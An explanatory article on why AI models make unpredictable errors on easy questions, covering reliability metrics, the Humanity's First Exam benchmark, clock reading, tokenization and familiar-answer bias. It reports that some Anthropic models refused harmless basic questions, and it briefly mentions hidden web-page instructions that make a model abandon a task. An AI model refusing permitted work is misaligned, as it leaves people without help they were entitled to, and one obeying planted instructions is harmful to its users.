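# Unpredictable AI errors on easy questions, and what they mean for trust and reliability

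## What is an unpredictable error on an easy item?

An unpredictable error on an easy item is a mistake that an AI system makes on a question most people would answer correctly and quickly, with no sign in the question or the answer that the system would get it wrong. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They learn from huge amounts of text, and now images too, to produce a fitting continuation of the user's input. The best models solve problems that occupy professional mathematicians, but they sometimes miscount a few objects in a picture.

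One question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of elementary questions from Google DeepMind, includes a picture of coffee mugs. The model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several frontier models (the most capable available at the time), from more than one company, get it wrong. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives an older example. Language models could by then add numbers of 50 digits or more, yet one could fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The user might get the right sum, 4005, by typing "3913 + 92 =" instead, or by sending the same prompt again.

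Both examples have three properties that people tend to conflate: the question is easy for people, nothing about it suggests that the model will get it wrong, and the error is obvious to anyone who looks.

An easy item is a question or task that most people without special training get right quickly. People can still make mistakes on easy items; those who tried the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept got about nine in ten right.

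Unpredictability is a separate matter, because a model can also fail easy questions predictably. Early language models could not add 20 and 183, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these failures did little harm because they were so common that nobody used the models for addition. Failures on easy sums become a problem once a model handles long sums well. A person who can add 50-digit numbers can certainly add 3913 and 92, and users naturally assume the same of the model. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as its frequency, because human intuitions about how an AI system's ability on one task extends to the next are badly off.

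An obvious error is easy to catch only for someone who looks at the picture and counts the mugs, and users usually ask a model to count so that they don't have to. The model answers only "5", which is a plausible number of mugs. Checking the answer means repeating the whole task, so on easy tasks a full check undoes most of the benefit of delegating. If a program sends ten thousand photographs to a model and writes the counts into a spreadsheet, a person may never look at the photographs. The famous examples are slightly misleading because they are errors that somebody noticed. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, began by collecting failures that had spread on social media.

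### Tokens and sampling

The same words can produce a right answer and then a wrong one, and explaining why starts with how a language model receives text. Software first cuts the text into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which one OpenAI encoding splits into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!", so the model receives "token" as one unit rather than five letters.

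The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Engineers call this step "sampling", and it usually involves some chance. If the model gives "4" a probability of 90% and "5" a probability of 8%, most users will see 4 and a few will see 5. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

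That should make every answer identical, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All thousand agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum affects the last digits of the result, and that order changed with the number of requests the server was handling. When the engineers kept the order constant, all thousand texts matched.

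Two different answers can both be correct, as "Queens" and "New York City" can be, since Queens is in New York City. A model that always gives the same output for a question will repeat any mistake in it. Sampling explains why a model can get a question right once and wrong another time, but not why the wrong answer had a substantial probability.

### Accuracy, reliability and reliance

Accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly. Reliability is stricter because it requires the system to answer correctly every time, even when a question is repeated or slightly reworded.

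Suppose two models both have 95% accuracy on the same hundred questions. Model A always fails the same five, while Model B has a random 5% chance of failing any question. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish such systems. (They study AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.) A user can distinguish them by asking each question ten times. A gets 95 of the hundred right every time, while B has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting any given question right all ten times. The user can learn which five questions A fails and stop asking them, but B's failures have no pattern to learn.

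Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a measure of consistency. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)² and average over the tasks. Over many runs, model A would score 1 and model B about 0.81. The five questions that A always fails count as perfectly consistent, which is one reason why consistency is only part of what they mean by reliability. The other parts are robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). They also hold that failing in expected ways is preferable to failing rarely but unpredictably. This seems hard to dispute for two systems with similar error rates, but it can't be right at every rate of failure, since a model that always fails is completely predictable and useless.

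A user needs calibrated reliance, which means using an output when it is right and checking or rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting or avoiding output that would have been right. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) expects the same users to do both, delegating tasks where the model is unreliable and keeping tasks where it is reliable. He attributes this to errors being "local", meaning that performance changes between questions that look alike, and "opaque", meaning that the user sees at most an average quality. Out of a hundred answers from model B, a user who accepts everything accepts about five errors, and a user who refuses to use the model loses about ninety-five correct answers. To do better without checking every answer, the user needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong.

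### Fabricated facts and attacks

"Hallucination" usually means plausible but invented content, such as a citation to an article that does not exist, though people often use the word for any mistake by a language model. A reader cannot spot an invented citation just by looking at it, and most people could not have supplied the real one. The mug error is different because the model misreads a picture that contains everything it needs. The two kinds of error can overlap. If a user asks about an event that never happened and the model supplies details, it has invented facts and also missed something a person might have caught.

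Errors that an attacker provokes are a different problem. For instance, someone can hide an instruction in a web page that makes a model reading the page abandon an easy task. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such attacks and measure behaviour under natural variation and incidental faults, which is the right boundary here too. When researchers search for ordinary questions that models fail, the errors they find still count, because any user could ask the same questions in good faith.

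### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

People noticed long before chatbots that machines do badly at things people do without effort. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had a very long time to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the work involved, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and one of Rabanser's co-authors, has argued that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which ones will turn out hard.

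The mug example fits Moravec's pattern well enough, since counting mugs depends on seeing them. The failed addition does not fit, because computers have always been good at arithmetic. Moravec was also comparing whole kinds of task. A user can plan around a weakness in one kind of task, for instance by not giving the machine pictures, but unevenness between neighbouring tasks is harder to plan around.

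Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) named this unevenness the "jagged technological frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on either side of the frontier, with no obvious sign of which side a task is on. In their experiment, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked either without AI or with GPT-4, then the strongest model available. On 18 tasks that the model could handle, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster. The researchers chose one further task to be beyond the model's ability, a business case that required combining spreadsheet figures with hints in interview notes. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those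 who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Since roughly one in six consultants failed the business case without AI, it was not an easy item, and the study is evidence only of how hard it is to tell which tasks a model will fail.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, brought easy questions into the discussion on 25 July 2024. He posted about "jagged intelligence", meaning that models can solve complex mathematical problems and also "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He added that "it's not always obvious which is which". *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes that line and credits him with the term. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing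 list, reproduces an exchange that makes the credit slightly less clear. Three minutes after Karpathy's post, Ethan Mollick, one of Dell'Acqua's co-authors, replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it before.

### Measuring jaggedness

A loose metaphor is hard to track from one model to the next. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind dated January of that year, suggest measuring it against a human baseline. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread of people's scores around the average), and compute

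z = (x − μ) / σ

so that z gives the model's distance from the human average in units of human variation. They cap z at a limit such as plus or minus 3, to stop one superhuman score from swamping the rest. The set of z values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of those values:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the average of the z values. Their worked example uses two tasks, the competition mathematics of AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and two Google models.

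| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | +1.99 | 14.25 | +2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks in about the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved far more in visual reasoning than in mathematics. A low J does not mean that a model is good, because a system equally far below people on every task would score 0.

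Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration and do not endorse the two benchmarks. They describe the mathematics baseline as an expert average but the visual one as a human average. If the mathematics baseline were also ordinary adults, the mathematics score would presumably be higher and the index larger. They also stress that jaggedness is an inherently anthropocentric concept, since a model looks jagged only to the extent that its profile differs from the human one. No single person is equally good at everything, which is why the baseline is a population, and even a population is better at some things than others. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as that population would count as smooth. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that it may be a passing stage on the way to more general systems.

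A more basic limit of the index is that each z value is based on an average over a whole benchmark, which can hide errors on easy items. A model could match people's average in arithmetic and in every other subject, and so have an index of 0, but still get 3913 plus 92 wrong on one attempt and right on the next.

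## How often do current models fail easy questions?

The most detailed recent figures come from Humanity's First Exam, the set of elementary questions that includes the coffee mugs. Kelly (2026) announced it on 24 November 2026 in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The best of the 18 models in the main results failed about 2% of single attempts, and the worst failed about 31%. The researchers picked these questions because models had failed them, so someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary easy question should probably expect fewer errors, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

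### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues sorted the failures they had collected into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, putting lists in order and reading text in pictures. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or a look at the picture, and absurd for a strong model to get wrong. They asked each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, every question four times, and kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. By the end of June 2026, they had 321 questions.

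Next they wrote four variants of each question, changing the names, the order of the clauses or the picture but keeping the skill and difficulty the same. Each variant also had to produce at least one failure, this time from a panel of seven models. A question and its variants form a "family". In one published family, the original question asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask for the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. The questions in a family have different answers, so answering one correctly does not give a model the answers to the others.

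The researchers completed 315 families. Four people who had neither written nor reviewed the question then answered each original with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. They were right 80.3% of the time, which is rather low for questions meant to be easy. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people got the original right, and another 115 after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or similar flaws. They then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. Of these, 316 include pictures and 228 are text only.

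People were right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions that were kept. A fresh group would probably score a little lower, because the researchers used the same four answers per question both to choose which questions to keep and to calculate this score. The reviewers attributed all 50 wrong answers to human slips rather than unclear questions. The researchers have published 28 of the question families and keep the other 108 private to limit the risk that companies tune their models to the test.

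### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools such as web search or code. Kelly and colleagues score the answers in several ways. If a model gave n answers to a prompt and c of them were correct, then

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers, drawn at random from the n, is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct.

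If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs, its pass@1 on that prompt is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers. Each set includes at least three correct answers, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 sets have four correct answers, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
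| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is right only half the time can still have a perfect pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is correct. The score makes sense in programming, where software can often test several attempts and keep one that works. It is of little use to someone who asks once and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

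The family versions combine the four prompts j in a family:

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@4ⱼ)

family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ pass^4ⱼ

Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of sixteen answers, four to each of four prompts, is correct, and family pass^4 is the chance that all sixteen are correct. Suppose a model answers each prompt six times and makes one mistake in total. Its accuracy is 96% (23 of 24), but its family pass^4 is only 33%.

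### The scores

The table shows results for nine of the 18 models, each at the highest "reasoning effort" tested, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | Four runs of one prompt (pass^4) | Whole family (family pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
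| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

With only 136 families, the family scores are uncertain by several points. Astra scored 92.4% ± 4.3 points and Sol scored 86.9% ± 5.2, so Astra's higher rank could be partly due to chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The last three models are small, fast ones.

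Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families, although both scores are based on the same answers. Astra fails 2.2% of single attempts and Opus fails 8.8%. The gap is wider on whole families because Opus fails four times as often and has sixteen chances to fail in each family.

Most of the widening comes from combining four prompts rather than from repeating each one. When a model has to get one prompt right four times, Astra drops from 97.8% to 97.5% and Opus from 91.2% to 87.8%, which widens the gap only to 9.7 points. Requiring the same of four prompts at once roughly raises each score to the fourth power, which gives about 90% for Astra (0.975⁴) and about 59% for Opus (0.878⁴). The actual family scores are a few points higher because a model that fails one prompt is slightly more likely to fail others in the same family, so the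 failures are concentrated in fewer families. The link is weak, since among the top 12 models, most families with any failure have only one prompt that the model fails, and it gets the other three right in all six runs.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half comes from prompts that it got right in only some runs. Astra is not typical. Its pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so it had mixed results on hardly any prompts. It gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, and the scores imply that around 66 of them came from eleven prompts that it failed every time. Astra is therefore close to the imaginary model A, which always fails the same five questions in a hundred, and asking it the same question again would expose very few of its errors.

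Every model in the top 12 has a family pass@4 between 99.3% and 100%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail, they usually have the underlying ability but don't use it consistently. This seems too generous to the models, because a model gets 100% on a family if it can answer just one of the four prompts in at least half its runs. Astra's eleven persistent failures look like questions it can't answer under the conditions of the test, even though it can answer very similar ones.

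Scores are rising. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that was not on either panel used to select the questions, has a family score of 54.2%, compared with 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Comparing new models with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would be less fair, because those two were on the panels and the researchers chose prompts partly because they had failed them.

Twelve of the 18 models also beat the 90.8% that people managed on single attempts. So the best models make fewer mistakes on these questions than a person working without tools, but people are surprised by which questions they get wrong. Nobody has measured how people would do on whole families. If each human answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get sixteen in a row about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, since someone who has worked out an answer once will usually give it again, but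 it shows that a family score of 92.4% is hard to reach. But human slips don't explain the models' failures, because the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 hardly changes when Kelly and colleagues keep only the 86 families whose original question all four people got right.

### From test scores to ordinary use

Astra fails about one easy prompt in 45 on a single attempt. Its headline score of 92.4% is easy to misread because it measures sets of sixteen answers to four different prompts, and about one set in thirteen fails. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) instead reported that roughly one in thirteen easy questions trips up the best model on repeated tries.

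The models very likely did worse on these questions than they would on a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues discarded the questions that none of their models failed. If only one easy question in twenty passed this filter, and Astra always answered the other nineteen correctly, its error rate on all easy questions would be about one in 900 (0.1%) rather than one in 45. The true fraction is unknown because they don't report how many candidate questions every model got right. Astra may also fail some of the discarded questions, since a new model can fail where older ones did not.

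More than half of the prompts include a picture, and the models do worse on those. The top nine models have family scores between 83% and 97% on text alone and between 64% and 89% with pictures. Someone who uses a chatbot only for written questions should therefore see fewer of these errors than the overall score suggests, and someone who uses it to read diagrams may see more.

The ban on tools was fair, since the people had no calculators either, but in much real use models do have tools. A chatbot that can run code could write a short program to sort a list or count letters, which would presumably remove some of the errors on text. Running code would help less with the mugs, because the program would still need the mugs' locations as input.

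Some of the failures are refusals rather than wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues count them because they think a model should not refuse a harmless, basic task. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, and its family score would be 67.4% instead of 63.0% if those refusals counted as correct. A refusal is as much a failure as a wrong answer for a company that wants a job done without supervision, but it is a harmless nuisance for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, so the higher figure is more relevant to that person.

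A wrong answer key can also make a good model look bad. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit from September 2026, found incorrect reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks it examined, and concluded that these flaws substantially understate what the models can do. The 115 discarded families show that easy questions can have such flaws too. After the final test, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, and it flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct, too few to change the overall findings. Faulty keys could matter more for Astra, because a model that consistently gives the correct answer will be marked wrong in all six runs if the key is wrong, and nearly all of Astra's failures occur in all six runs.

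Other features of the test make the models look better than they would in ordinary use. The models ran at high effort, while people often use faster and cheaper settings. At low effort, Astra's accuracy on single attempts is 94.9% and its family score is 74.3%. Each prompt was also a single question with no earlier conversation, while real conversations can run to many pages and real tasks often involve a sequence of steps.

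For these reasons, the scores are a poor guide to how many errors a given user will see. They are more useful for comparing models, since all 18 answered the same prompts and 16 were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The scores also show that every one of these models still fails some questions that most people get right.

### The same question every day

Measuring the error rate in ordinary use would require a sample of ordinary questions, ideally each asked many times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun this kind of testing. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. They then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Some questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed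 civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, consistency, timeliness, transparency about sources and uncertainty, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Full Fact defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is worded differently.

The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. They were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other weaknesses were more common. The models sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

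The daily repetition can find errors that Humanity's First Exam would miss. If a model has a 2% chance of getting a question wrong each time someone asks it, six runs will show no errors about 89% of the time, making the question look safe. Seventy daily runs have a 76% chance of catching at least one error. But six runs close together isolate the model's own randomness. Over ten weeks, a company may update its model, a web page the chatbot relies on may change, or the facts may change. A different answer could have any of these causes, though the cause makes no difference to a user who relied on the earlier answer.

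Full Fact's questions aren't all easy, either. Most people would have to look up how voter ID rules differ between England and Scotland. The set is also small, and the charity chose topics that matter to the public, so a handful of inconsistencies can't be turned into a percentage for chatbot use as a whole. The exercise does add evidence that answers vary on questions that weren't selected because a model had failed them. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity will publish its results in full and plans more reports over the coming year.

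The Open Data Institute, a British organisation, has tested language models on questions about public services, such as what capital gains tax is. All the models showed extremely high variance with a "long tail", which the institute regards as a sign of unreliability. Giving models examples to follow is a common way to get better answers, but in this test it made them less accurate.

### Clocks

A model's average score across many skills can hide one that is much worse than the rest. Reading analog clocks has been a well-known example. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, and tried it on eleven models and five people. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best model read 13.3% correctly. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model's score had reached 66.7% by 16 September 2026.

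That is a fivefold improvement in a year, so the 2025 figure is badly out of date. But the best model still misread one clock in three, while people misread about one in nine. A user who knew only that top models now get well over 90% of easy questions right would not expect this. The score applies only to ClockBench's clock faces, which may be harder to read than a typical kitchen clock, and newer models may have since passed it.

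Drawing a clock is a separate task, usually done by different models that generate pictures from a written description. In *It's Always 10:10*, dated 8 October, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 of these models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models among them got all three clocks right in 34% of pictures when the request gave the times in digits. Describing the positions of the hands in words did not help (30%), but adding a drawing of a dial as a reference raised the figure to 75%.

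As with the family scores, a picture fails if any one of its parts is wrong. If errors on the three clocks were independent, a 34% success rate for pictures would mean that about 70% of single clocks were right. The errors also have a strong pattern. When the request mentioned no time, 67% of the pictures showed all three clocks at 10:10, the time watches almost always show in advertisements.

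## Why does a capable model get an easy question wrong?

Models get easy questions wrong for several unrelated reasons. One is that a model tends to produce whatever was common in its training data, even when the user has asked for something else. For example, image generators keep drawing clocks set to 10:10 when asked for other times. Other errors come from the form in which a question reaches the model, from what its training rewarded, or from chance.

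Kelly and colleagues estimated how common each kind of failure is in Humanity's First Exam. For each of the 1,492 cases in which a model failed a prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer and labelled its main cause. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling and chose the same cause 84% of the time. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, including 31% that misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% that miscounted objects. In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Another 132 (about 9%) were slips in simple text procedures.

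These shares depend on the mix of questions and models. More than half of the prompts include a picture. The six lowest-ranked models gave about two thirds of all the wrong answers, so the breakdown describes weaker models better than the best ones. The labels also describe only the errors in the answers, not what happened inside the model to cause them.

### Letters inside tokens

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as four tokens, "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and the usual explanation for such errors is that it never receives the separate letters.

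That explanation is incomplete. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the times it occurs in each token. DEEPSEEK has 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 D and 0 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 Es. A model that had learned the spelling of each token could therefore count letters by adding. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave several models a spelling test and found that they do robustly encode how their tokens are spelled. The difficulty is retrieving the spellings and adding up the letter counts without writing anything down. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing, spells the word out, keeps a tally, and gets the answer right. Once the letters are written out one by one, counting them is much like counting words.

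Tokens seem to make some tasks harder. *CharBench* (2025), a test of finding and counting letters, reports an average accuracy of 50.3%. When the task was to locate a letter, the length of the token containing it was the feature most strongly correlated with performance. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested models on counting either one word or one letter in passages of at least 50 words. GPT-4o counted the word correctly in at least one of five attempts for every passage, but counted the letter correctly that often for only 15% of passages. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 met the same standard for every passage on both tasks. The two tasks are not quite comparable, because a letter usually occurs far more often in a passage than a word does.

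Other counting errors have little to do with tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) compared lists of ordinary items with lists of random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item. Every model did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the number of tokens were the problem. One model tended to answer with certain numbers when it was wrong, and gave "12" for 85% of lists with eleven items. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found a similar pattern in letter counting, where small models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered "1" to most questions, whatever the word.

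### Position and number in pictures

A model that reads pictures usually has an image encoder, a separate network that turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers for the language model. To count the mugs without steam, the system has to separate each mug from its neighbours, work out which ones are at the front, check each for steam, keep a total and write it as a word or digit. You can't tell from a wrong total which step failed.

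There is good evidence that the encoder contributes to errors about position. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one object was left of, right of, above or below another, and traced the loss of information to CLIP, a widely used encoder. The suggested reason is that CLIP's training data contained few examples that depended on spatial arrangement. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained the encoder towards a different goal, or recorded each patch's place in two dimensions instead of flattening the picture into one long row. Both changes improved spatial reasoning, but neither fixed it. This suggests that the encoder is a cause of these errors, though probably not the only one.

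To find out where a model goes wrong when counting objects in an image, researchers train a probe, a simple program that reads a fact from the numbers inside a network. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the number of objects from the encoder's output with 99.37% accuracy, and that the information survived through most of the language model. The model still gave wrong totals, apparently because it failed at the last step, turning a quantity into a number word.

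A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, provide stronger evidence by retraining only the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into words. Accuracy rose by up to 21%. If the encoder had already lost the count, retraining the output layer could not have recovered it.

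So miscounts often don't come from a failure to see, at least in models whose internals researchers can examine. This may not hold for the closed commercial models in Humanity's First Exam, or for its more cluttered pictures. In 16% of the failed cases there, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping another or drawn over, such as a key in a bunch. But 173 of the 303 counting errors were near misses, typically off by one, which could come from either a missed object or a faulty last step.

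### The pull of the familiar

McCoy and colleagues predicted from the way language models learn that common answers would displace correct ones. A model learns to find a probable continuation of a text, and by Bayes' rule

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. If only one answer fits, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and how common the answers are should not matter. But a model's estimates are never exact, so it gives wrong answers a small probability of fitting, and a very common wrong answer can come out more probable than the right one.

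One test of this used a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", so the two differ by one letter. GPT-4 decoded one sentence as "their names were changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted". Suppose, for illustration, that the model's reading of the code favours "chanted" by 90% to 10%, but "changed" is 20 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying these gives weights of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "changed", so the wrong word gets a probability of 2 / 2.9, or 69%.

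GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages written in a shift cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the cipher was the same. It also decoded at least half of messages correctly for the three shifts most common on the internet (1, 3 and 13 places), but fewer than 3% for every other shift. The effect also appeared when models counted the words in a list, as they were often more accurate when the right answer was a multiple of ten.

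Altered riddles are closer to easy questions than rot-13 decoding, which few people can do quickly. A well-known riddle describes a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that no trick is needed, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. Nine models solved 84.9% of the originals but only 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred people did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had applied a trick where none was needed.

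The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically sensible, because questions ending in "How is this possible?" usually have one, but they reply that the models still didn't check whether this particular question needed one. A more serious limit is that they ran every model without extended reasoning, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91% right across both kinds of riddle.

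A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't handle the new logic. Malek and colleagues ruled this out as the full explanation by comparing three versions of a puzzle:

- In the original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because a meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. Two colours must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.
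- The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one meets a yellow one, and all 47 end up maroon.
- The reworded version keeps the easy logic but replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

All nine models in the comparison did better on the reworded questions than on the easy ones that resembled the famous puzzles. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 33% to 52%. Both versions used the same logic, so the familiar wording must have caused part of the failure. The effect was smaller for OpenAI's o3, which rose from 75% to 80%, or about three more questions out of 64.

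### Imitation without the rule

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small model that solves hard puzzles but fails trivial ones. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, used an ordinary program to solve each one, and wrote every solution as a row of tokens: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model learned only from these rows.

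The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, but it failed a board that was one move from finished. On a board that was already finished, where the correct output was just a full stop, it made a few moves and then attempted an impossible one. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of over 97%. The software always took the most probable move, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

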